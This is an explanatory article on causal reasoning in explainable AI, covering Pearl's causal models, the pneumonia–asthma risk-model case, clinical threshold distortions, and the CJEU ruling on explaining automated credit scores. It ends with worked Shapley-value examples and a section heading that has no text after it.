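# Causal reasoning in explainable AI for high-stakes decisions

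## Explanations, correlations and causal models

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer fits to past records and then applies to new ones. For example, a model fitted to the files of earlier patients can estimate a new patient's chance of dying. Hospitals, lenders, employers and courts use such models to help decide who gets a treatment, a loan, a job interview or bail, and the people affected want to know the reasons and what they can do about them. The mathematical study of cause and effect developed separately from XAI. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) reviewed 51 publications that touch on both fields and found no clear shared view of how the two relate.

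### Two readings of one question

Suppose a model gives a patient with pneumonia a low risk of death, and the doctor asks why it did so. She may want to know which entries in the patient's file lowered the score, and by how much. Anyone with access to the model can find this out by changing an entry and running the model again. Or she may want to know what makes patients like this one live or die. That depends on their lungs, the bacteria and the hospital's care, and she can't learn it by rerunning the model.

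An explanation is *faithful to the model* if it correctly reports how the decision model uses its inputs. It is *true of the world* if it correctly reports what causes the outcome that the model predicts. An explanation can have either property without the other. If a pneumonia model has learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk, an explanation that says asthma lowers the patient's risk can be faithful to the model but medically false. Conversely, a doctor who attributes a high score to the patient's smoking may have identified a real cause of the patient's risk, but be wrong about how the model produced the score if smoking was never entered in the file.

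Which property an explanation needs depends on how the listener will use it. An engineer looking for a software fault needs an explanation that is faithful to the model, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs one that is true about the world, because the treatment will act on the patient.

### Structural causal models and causal graphs

Two variables correlate when knowing one helps to predict the other. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework dominates work on causality in AI, points out in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) that probability theory has a notation for the correlation between symptoms and diseases, but none for the fact that symptoms do not cause diseases. The geneticist Sewall Wright had met the same difficulty in the 1920s. He could write the severity of a symptom as y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease and u stands for everything else that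 affects the symptom. But the equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom produced the disease. Wright therefore drew a diagram beside the equation, with an arrow from the disease to the symptom.

Pearl's framework uses both equations and a diagram. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations describing how each variable's direct causes and unobserved factors determine its value. A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects.

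Take an invented hospital ward. Let S be the severity of a patient's illness (1 for severe, 0 for mild), T the treatment (1 if the patient gets it, 0 if not) and Y a recovery score on which higher is better. The equation for recovery is

Y = 2T − S + U

where U collects whatever else helps or hinders the patient and nobody has recorded. Treatment adds two points and severe illness takes one away. Doctors look at severity before they decide whom to treat, so T has an equation of its own with S in it. The graph has an arrow from S to T, another from S to Y, and a third from T to Y. Severity is here a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

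A missing arrow in a causal graph is a stronger assumption than an arrow that is present. Drawing an arrow only allows for a direct influence, which the data may later show to be close to zero, whereas omitting it assumes that there is none. Pearl stresses that the assumptions lie in the arrows the author leaves out.

An *intervention*, written do(T = 1), sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. To compute its result, one replaces the equation for T with T = 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, one erases the arrows that point into T. A regression equation, fitted to data to describe or predict, can look identical to an equation in a causal model. But as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference*, it describes only relations in the observed world and gives no rule for computing the result of an intervention. The replacement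 rule assumes that the other mechanisms stay the same. Wang and colleagues note that this assumption can fail in practice, for instance when a treatment changes how patients behave or how the outcome is measured.

Suppose that half of the patients are severe cases, that doctors treat 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones, and that U averages zero in every group. Treated patients then score 1.2 on average and untreated patients −0.2, a gap of 1.4, but moving everyone from do(T = 0) to do(T = 1) would raise the average by 2. Confounding makes the gap in the records too small because most of the severe cases are in the treated group. If severe illness lowered the score by four points instead of one, treated patients would average −1.2 and untreated patients −0.8, so the treatment would look harmful even though it adds two points to every patient's score.

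### Three levels of question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) named this scheme the Pearl Causal Hierarchy. Its popular name is the "ladder of causation".

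Association concerns what seeing one thing reveals about another. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases in which x was present. For example, a shop can establish from its till receipts that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy dental floss. Intervention concerns what will happen if somebody acts, and is written P(y | do(x)). The receipts cannot show what sales will be if the shop doubles the price, even if they cover earlier price rises, because market conditions may have been quite different then. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same individual had something been different. Pearl writes its probability as P(y_x | x′, y′), the chance that y would have occurred under x for someone in whom x′ and y′ actually occurred. His example is what Joe would have earned had he finished college, given that he left after two years and earns what he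 does now.

Interventions are easy to confuse with counterfactuals, which depend on what actually happened. Wang and colleagues borrow an example to show the difference. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. As an intervention, guessing heads has no effect compared with guessing tails, since both win half the time. As a counterfactual, given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

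Someone who can answer questions at a higher level can answer those below it, but not the reverse. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), each step up "requires strictly stronger assumptions or data". Most risk scores are at the lowest level, association, because they come from supervised learning, in which a computer fits a rule to past cases with known outcomes. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lists supervised learning under association and places algorithms that try out actions and learn from the results under intervention. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also describes standard machine-learning models as generally limited to observational questions. Pearl argues that neither more data of the same kind nor a better fit would move them to a higher level, because the records contain only what people observed. A faithful explanation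 of a risk score therefore describes, first of all, associations found in past records.

### A counterfactual worked through

One patient on the invented ward was severely ill (S = 1), got no treatment (T = 0), and had a recovery score of Y = 0. Pearl's method uses three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction, to work out what her score would have been with treatment.

1. Abduction: use what happened to work out the unobserved factor. Putting her values into the recovery equation gives 0 = 2 × 0 − 1 + U, so U must be 1.
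2. Action: replace the equation for treatment by T = 1, and leave the rest of the model as it is.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome for this patient, with her own S and her own U. The result is Y = 2 × 1 − 1 + 1 = 2.

With treatment she would have scored 2. An interventional calculation gives an average of 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 under do(T = 1), because U averages zero among all severely ill patients. Her score would have been higher than this average because her actual score of 0 was already one point above the average of −1 for untreated severe cases. The abduction step attributes that extra point to something about her that treatment would not have changed.

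The example had a neat answer because we knew the form of the recovery equation and both its coefficients, and U was simply added, so a single observation determined U exactly. When the equations are not linear, the answer also depends on how the unobserved factors vary across people. Pearl notes that data generally cannot answer such counterfactual questions unless we know the form of the equations. This matters for explanation because families and courts ask questions like "would she have lived if we had treated her?"

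### Potential outcomes and identifiability

Statisticians often describe the same idea in terms of *potential outcomes*, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to observational studies in 1974. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), her score with treatment, and Y(0), her score without it. The causal effect on her is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). For the patient above this is 2 − 0 = 2, but the hospital recorded only Y(0). A patient either gets the treatment or does not, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Researchers call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

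Researchers usually estimate a treatment's average effect. If they assign the treatment at random, the two groups differ only by chance, and the difference between their mean outcomes estimates that effect. But even a perfect trial leaves questions about individuals unanswered. Suppose the same proportion of patients die in both groups. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save some patients and kill just as many others. Pearl points out that the trial cannot distinguish these cases because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

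Without a trial, we need to know whether we can answer the causal question from ordinary records. A causal quantity is *identifiable* if one can compute it from the available kind of data, given stated causal assumptions. Under Pearl's formal definition, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of data must also imply the same value for the causal quantity. Identifying the average effect of a decision depends mainly on two conditions.

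One is that there be no hidden confounding: the records must include enough of the common causes of decision and outcome that, among people with the same recorded traits, the decision is as good as random. On the invented ward severity is the only confounder. If the hospital recorded it, an analyst can compare treated with untreated patients among the severe cases, do the same among the mild ones, and average the two differences according to how common each group is:

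average effect = Σ P(S = s) × [E(Y | T = 1, S = s) − E(Y | T = 0, S = s)]

E stands for the average, and the sum runs over the two values of s. Each bracket equals 2, so the formula gives the right answer, 2. If nobody recorded severity, the analyst has only the raw gap of 1.4, and data from a million more patients would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2.

The other condition, positivity, is that every kind of person has some chance of receiving each decision. If the doctors treated every severe case and no mild ones, treated patients would average 1 and untreated patients 0. The true equation, Y = 2T − S + U, would fit these records, but so would Y = T + U, in which severity has no effect and treatment has half the effect, and Y = S + U, in which treatment has no effect. Nobody could tell from the records which equation was correct, because they would include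 no severely ill patients who went untreated. Another common requirement is that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes, which vaccines, for example, violate.

Analysts can check positivity, at least roughly, by looking for groups that always received the same decision. Hidden confounding is harder to check. For a graph like the ward's, with an arrow between every pair of variables, Pearl shows that the assumptions have no testable consequences in the data, so analysts must rely on the graph being correct. Randomisation prevents hidden confounding by design, but Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, observe that it is often impractical or unethical in high-stakes settings. Developers usually have only records of past decisions by doctors or caseworkers, from which they can rarely recover the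 rules those people followed.

### The explanations that people receive

A *feature attribution* gives each input, or feature, a share of the prediction. The most popular kind uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. The method reveals a person's inputs to the model one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages those changes over all possible orders.

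Doing this requires an assumption about the inputs not yet revealed, and that assumption affects what the explanation describes. The interventional version fills them in as though they were unrelated to the known inputs. The observational, or conditional, version fills them in with values that usually accompany the known ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on a model that predicts death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index a share of exactly zero. The observational version gave it a positive share because it correlates with inputs the model did use, and so misdescribed how the model works.

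Chen and colleagues nevertheless defend both versions, for different purposes. Using records from an online lending site, they ranked each applicant's inputs by their shares and reset them one by one to the average. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted odds of default much faster, as one would expect of an explanation faithful to the model. They then used data on gene activity in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the observational ranking found more of the 40, because the fitted model used only a few genes from each correlated group.

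The observational version spreads credit over everything that correlates with the outcome, whether or not it is a cause, so Chen and colleagues' phrase "true to the data" does not mean *true of the world*. This version can produce a better shortlist of genes for laboratory testing, but Chen and colleagues could count the causal genes on the list only because they had chosen which genes were causal. Researchers still disagree about the two versions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) presents both the case for using the interventional version almost everywhere and the objection that it tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in real people.

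A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the inputs would have led the model to a different decision. For example, a bank's model would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been 5,000 higher. The explanation comes from changing input values and rerunning the model. This does not account for how the applicant would get a higher income or what else in her life would change along with it, so the explanation is not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, as Carloni and colleagues point out.

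*Recourse* is advice to a rejected person on how to be accepted later. Because it concerns actions, it belongs at the level of intervention, even when it comes from a counterfactual explanation.

*Outcome feedback* means using the outcomes of decisions to check or revise a model and its explanations. It is subject to the fundamental problem of causal inference, since a bank must make a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it.

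### The claim under test

Kern and colleagues argue that reliable decision algorithms must build on causal reasoning, because a decision is an intervention that helps bring about the outcome the model predicts. Carloni and colleagues take a similar view of explanations, and some researchers argue formally that every explanation needs a causal model. The nine cases test the narrower claim that an explanation needs a causal model, and cannot rest on correlations alone, when people use it to decide what to do about a patient, an applicant, a defendant or an experiment. Kern and colleagues also give two reasons for caution. Predictive associations may be enough where the decision does not alter the outcome, as with hospital discharge, which typically does not change the course of the underlying disease. And where the causal assumptions are pure speculation, a causal claim can do harm by giving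 decision-makers unfounded confidence. The cases therefore have to show that a correlational explanation misled someone, or would have, and that the causal knowledge offered in its place was good enough to do better.

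## Pneumonia and asthma: a true pattern that misleads treatment

In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A model would estimate each patient's chance of dying. Doctors would admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project came to reject its most accurate models.

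Those models were neural networks, which combine their inputs through so many fitted numbers that nobody can tell from inspecting them how the model reaches a prediction. Researchers usually measure a risk model's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one of the project's two datasets, the neural network reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that scores patients by adding up weighted inputs.

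The project also tried a method that produces if-then rules, which was less accurate but which people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors regard asthma as a danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the records was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

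The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could correct it, for instance by removing the asthma entry or retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they could not see what else the network had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially careful treatment, the network might recommend sending them home too. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

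### How good care makes a disease look protective

Suppose that doctors send 95 per cent of asthmatic pneumonia patients to intensive care, where 8 per cent of them die. The remaining 5 per cent get ordinary care, and 30 per cent of these die. These numbers are invented, but they show how the pattern arises. The death rate among all asthmatics is

0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.091

or 9.1 per cent. If 11 per cent of other patients die, a model that gives asthmatics the lower risk is correct, and it will stay correct for as long as doctors treat asthmatics in the same way.

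Suppose the hospital sends home the patients predicted to be at low risk, including asthmatics. If 30 per cent of all asthmatics die without intensive care, 300 of every 1,000 will die instead of 91. The prediction was accurate when asthmatics received intensive care, but sending them home because of it removes that care.

A causal graph of this hospital has an arrow from asthma to death, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. It also has an arrow from asthma to intensive care and one from intensive care to death, because patients with asthma get intensive care, which lowers their risk of dying. The death rate in the records combines the effects of both paths. Under the hospital's existing practice, asthma may even lower a pneumonia patient's overall risk. Sending asthmatics home removes the protective path and leaves the harmful one. The model estimates P(death | asthma), but the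 doctor deciding on admission needs P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)).

Even the 30 per cent may be the wrong answer to the doctor's question. It comes from the few asthmatics whom doctors kept out of intensive care, and if these were the mildest cases, the rate for all asthmatics would be higher. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's larger dataset as records of inpatients from 78 hospitals in 23 US states. These real records had a larger gap because they included nobody who had stayed at home, so positivity failed for the decision the model was meant to guide.

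The project's smaller dataset did include outpatients. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) fitted eleven models to 1,601 of its patients and tested them on another 686, and a neural network again predicted best. They counted death, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock as bad outcomes. Good treatment is then less likely to hide a dangerous illness, because an asthmatic who is admitted to intensive care for respiratory failure and survives still counts as a bad outcome. But the outcome also depends partly on doctors' decisions, so a hospital that uses intensive care more readily will appear to have sicker patients.

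### A model that doctors can read term by term

Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger dataset with a newer method, the *generalised additive model with pairwise interactions*, or GA2M. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that adding contributions never pushes the probability outside the range from 0 to 1. β₀ is a baseline score. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points a patient receives for one feature, such as age. In logistic regression each curve is a straight line, but here it can take any shape. Each fᵢⱼ adds points for a combination of two features, and a doctor can view it as a coloured map.

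The fitting procedure first finds a curve for each feature, then searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that would improve the predictions. The pneumonia data had 46 features and therefore 1,035 possible pairs. The final model used ten of these pairs, making 56 terms in all.

A doctor reads a term by looking up the patient's value on its curve. Being under 50 lowers the score by about 0.25, and being over 85 raises it by about 0.35. A temperature above 41.5°C adds one point or more. One extra point raises a 10 per cent risk of dying to about 23 per cent. The researchers also shifted every curve to average zero over the training patients, so deleting a term doesn't change the average score.

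The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also applied the methods to a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days of discharge, using 3,956 features and almost 300,000 patients. The AUCs were as follows:

| Method | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
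|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The readable GA2M beat both on pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost on readmission. The margins on pneumonia are small, and part of GA2M's lead over logistic regression came from how the models handled measurements such as age. Logistic regression used age bands that medical experts had drawn up for the original project. When the researchers gave GA2M the same kind of banded data, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

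### What happens when someone edits the asthma term

The new model also predicted a lower risk for asthmatics. Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

In the invented example, deleting the asthma term corrects only part of the error. A risk of 11 per cent corresponds to log-odds of −2.09, and 9.1 per cent to −2.30, so the term is about −0.21. (Lengerich and colleagues found an effect of this size in the real data, where a history of asthma reduced the odds of death by 20 per cent.) Deleting the term raises an asthmatic's predicted risk from 9.1 to 11 per cent, the same as for an otherwise identical patient without asthma. But if the risk without intensive care is 30 per cent, the correct term is about +1.24, and the estimate is still far too low. An expert who redraws the term needs another source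 for the 1.24, because the fitted model does not contain it.

Removing asthma from the data and refitting the model could be worse than deleting the asthma term from the fitted model. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature changes the curves for other features correlated with it. The pneumonia records also listed wheezing and chronic lung disease, so a refitted model might attribute some of asthma's apparent benefit to those features, where it would be harder to spot.

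Replacing the asthma term with a medically sensible one would probably lower the model's AUC slightly on the usual accuracy test. The test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the original term helps predict which of them died.

Caruana and colleagues found that two of the model's other terms, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, also appeared to lower the risk of death. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but called for further investigation before anyone edited the terms. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120. The researchers found that no patients had a recorded rate in that range, because hospitals had entered normal heart rates as zero.

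The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be noise. The researchers could not tell from the curve which explanation was right, and they caution that although their models show accurately how predictions are made, those predictions still rest on correlation.

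A reader finds such problems only when a term looks wrong. Cancer raised the predicted risk, as any doctor would expect, so its term looked right. But if cancer patients also received more intensive treatment, the records would understate how dangerous pneumonia is for them without that treatment. The term would still look plausible as long as the treatment shrank the effect of cancer without reversing it.

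### Jumps and reversals at treatment thresholds

Lengerich and colleagues, a different team that also includes Caruana, use these distortions as clues to how doctors treat patients. They first posted the work as a preprint, *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (2022), and published the final version in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2025. They start by observing that clinical guidelines often recommend that doctors act when a measurement passes a round number.

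In an invented example, an untreated patient's risk of death is 5 per cent at a blood-test reading of 2 and rises by five percentage points with each further unit. With treatment, the risk is 10 per cent at every reading. Doctors should therefore treat patients whose reading is above 3, where the untreated risk passes 10 per cent. If the guideline sets the threshold at 4, the death rate climbs to almost 15 per cent just below 4 and then drops to 10 per cent. Patients with readings between 3 and 4 run an avoidable risk. If doctors follow the guideline only loosely, the death rate rises and then falls gradually, with its peak at medium readings. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight combinations of treatment benefit and adherence to a threshold, and all the distortions they found were jumps or reversals of this kind.

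They then built a test for each. To test for a jump, they replace the stretch of the fitted curve around it with a straight line and compare how well the two versions account for the observed deaths:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

where f is the curve with the jump and f̃ the one with the straight line. A large T means that the jump fits the deaths better. To find reversals, they compute the slope between neighbouring points on the curve and look for places where its sign changes. They keep only humps, because a dip usually marks the healthy range of a measurement. They also refit the model on 100 random resamples of the patients to see which features of a curve might be due to chance.

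In the old pneumonia records, the risk of death rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80, but dropped when creatinine, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail, went above 5 milligrams per decilitre. A history of chest pain was associated with more than 30 per cent lower odds of death, and chronic lung disease with 18 per cent lower odds. Both associations had looked suspicious in 2015. Because they reappeared in the same dataset, the finding does not independently confirm that treatment was the cause.

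The other three datasets, MIMIC-II, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalisations from intensive care at a single medical centre over three decades. Some distortions faded over that time. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, although one at 80 remained. Another distortion persisted in all three datasets. The risk of death rose as blood sodium went above the healthy range, then declined from about 150 milliequivalents per litre, so patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, who were far closer to normal.

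MIMIC-IV also records treatments, so the researchers could check whether treatment changed at the same point as risk. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with sodium above 150. For creatinine, risk was highest at moderately raised levels, between 3 and 5, and the use of continuous dialysis increased sharply at 3 and again at 6. This is better evidence than the 2015 study had, because it shows that care changed as well as risk. Lengerich and colleagues infer that patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from the treatment that sicker patients get.

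That inference is about the effect of an intervention, and a matching pattern in treatment does not establish it. Some patients with very high creatinine may have had stable kidney disease for years, while a moderate rise can signal that several organs are suddenly failing, so the two groups may differ in more than their treatment. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing a causal link will require prospective studies, which follow patients forward under planned conditions.

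### Readable models as the remedy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should not use a model nobody can read and then attach an explanation to it. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the second model always matched the first, the first would be unnecessary. If they match only 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users do not know which. A readable model avoids this problem because it needs no second model to explain it, and this general lesson fits the pneumonia project's decision.

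Rudin calls it a myth that readable models predict less well on records whose entries have a clear meaning, such as age or number of past arrests. The pneumonia AUCs support her view. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, yet three rules using only age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County in Florida. Rudin expects such results because many different models usually fit a limited set of records almost equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable. This doesn't guarantee an accurate readable model in any given case, and Rudin concedes that finding one can take much more work.

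The asthma case also shows a limit of Rudin's remedy. The asthma rule came from a readable model and was faithful to it. The researchers recognised the danger because they knew things about asthma and hospital care that were not in the model. Rudin acknowledges that explanations in this field describe how a model works, not how the world works, and that confounding is widespread in medical data. Her definition of a readable model includes models that must obey known facts about their subject. A constraint that asthma may never lower the predicted risk would have prevented the reversed effect, but someone would have had to know to impose it. Even then, the fitted term for asthma would most likely have been zero, which is still too low.

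With GA2M, a doctor can go through all 56 terms and notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for, as happened with chest pain. Anyone could also have found the asthma error in the neural network by changing a patient's asthma entry from no to yes and seeing the predicted risk fall. But they would have had to think of trying asthma, and the effect might have varied with the patient's other entries.

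A readable model does not reveal the causes behind its terms, and the asthma term has two possible explanations. The North Carolina Medical Journal, introducing an interview with Caruana, reports that people with asthma tended to seek help as soon as they noticed symptoms and then received high-quality care. The 2015 paper credits intensive care, but gives no figures on how many asthmatics received it. The difference matters when a doctor decides whether to admit a patient, because an asthmatic who is sent home loses any protection that intensive care would have given her but keeps at least part of the benefit of coming early. Both explanations can produce the same asthma term, so researchers would need to know when each patient's symptoms began and what treatment followed to tell them apart.

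Sometimes even complete records would not be enough to learn the risk of leaving patients untreated. Caruana's example is a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. If the staff always follow the policy, positivity fails because the records contain no patients with these conditions who went without aspirin, and no model fitted to those records can learn their risk without it.

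## A refused phone contract: explaining the score or explaining the world

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her not creditworthy. The customer, whom the court documents call CK, wanted to know how the assessment had produced that result, and years of litigation followed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled what kind of explanation she could demand.

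Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit ratings, made the assessment. It told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The information also appeared to be false, since it showed CK to have very good credit. A court in Vienna, which had to decide what enforcing the 2019 ruling involved, asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The court then asked the CJEU what European law required.

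### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet had supplied only a score, and the phone company had made the decision. But as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU had held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

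The CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because people cannot readily understand either. Having a complex model does not excuse a company from explaining. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

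The judges also suggested a simple way for the company to meet its duty, though they did not make it compulsory. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to give CK a counterfactual explanation, telling CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to the model. The court added that if the real assessment differed from the result the company had reported to CK, the company had to explain the real one. The judgment does not require a company to show that the factors it uses cause people to fall behind on their bills. CK needs the explanation mainly so that she can give her view of the decision and contest it. Suppose the company tells her that she would have passed with a different address. That statement is faithful if the model would have passed her, even if moving has no effect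 on anyone's ability to pay. But she might well take it as advice or as a fact about borrowers.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right, too, concerns what the system and its users did. It covers decisions that significantly affect people and are based on systems the Act classes as high-risk, including most consumer credit scoring systems. The article's own start date was 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027, so the right is unlikely to be much use before then.

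American law is more explicit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons in an "adverse-action notice". According to the regulation's official commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored. The lender must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if she cannot see how it relates to her creditworthiness, and it need not explain how or why the factor counted against her. A lender can therefore comply without knowing what causes default.

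### How Shapley values divide a prediction

A lender that must name its principal reasons needs a way to rank the factors, and Shapley values can provide one. Let f be the model, n the number of features, and x one person's feature values. The method starts from a function v(S), the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. When no features are known, v(∅) is the average prediction for everybody, and when all are known, v is this person's actual prediction, f(x).

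Revealing feature i to someone who already knows the features in S changes the expected output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The share of feature i, written φᵢ, is the average of this change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, each with a weight of one half, and the share of the first feature is

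φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only this formula meets four conditions. The shares add up to the difference between the person's prediction and the average one. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs. A feature that never changes v gets nothing, and two features that always change v by the same amount get equal shares. These conditions are a large part of the method's appeal, but they do not settle how to calculate v(S), which requires an assumption about the features outside S.

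There are three main ways to average over the unknown features, and Chen and colleagues compared the first two. *Marginal* averaging is their interventional version, renamed here to avoid confusion with interventions on people's lives. *Conditional* averaging is their observational version, which computes E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. *Causal* averaging uses the values the unknown features would take if somebody set the known ones in the real world, and computes E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

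### The same customer under different graphs

An invented model decides on phone contracts. The feature X1 is 1 if the customer moved house in the past year, and X2 is 1 if she missed a bill. The model outputs X2, where 1 means refusal, and ignores X1. Half of all customers have moved, half have missed a bill, and the two features agree for 80 per cent of customers. One customer has moved and missed a bill, so the model refuses her. Her output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

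Three of the four values needed do not depend on the type of averaging. With nothing known, v(∅) is 0.5. Knowing about the missed bill makes the output certain, so v({2}) and v({1,2}) are both 1. Only v({1}), the expected output when we know that she moved but not whether she missed a bill, depends on the type of averaging.

Marginal averaging ignores the move and uses all customers, half of whom missed a bill. So v({1}) is 0.5, and the shares are

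φ₁ = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

φ₂ = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

Conditional averaging looks only at customers who moved, 80 per cent of whom missed a bill. Now v({1}) is 0.8, and the shares are

φ₁ = ½ (0.8 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.15

φ₂ = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.8) = 0.35

Causal averaging requires knowing how moving would affect people's bills. If moving causes missed bills, perhaps because letters go to the old address, then making everyone move would leave 80 per cent with a missed bill, so v({1}) is 0.8 and the shares are again 0.15 and 0.35. If missed bills cause moves, perhaps because landlords evict tenants in arrears, then making someone move would not change her earlier bills, so v({1}) is 0.5 and the shares are 0 and 0.5.

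Both stories fit the records perfectly. In each, 40 per cent of customers have done both things, 40 per cent have done neither, 10 per cent have done only the first and 10 per cent only the second. A company could not tell from even millions of such records whether the house move should get a share of 0.15 or none, because the answer depends on the direction of an arrow in the causal graph.

A lender that used the conditional version for its adverse-action notices might list the house move as a reason for the refusal. That would be a mistake under Regulation B, because the model does not score house moves.

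### Inputs to a program or facts about a person

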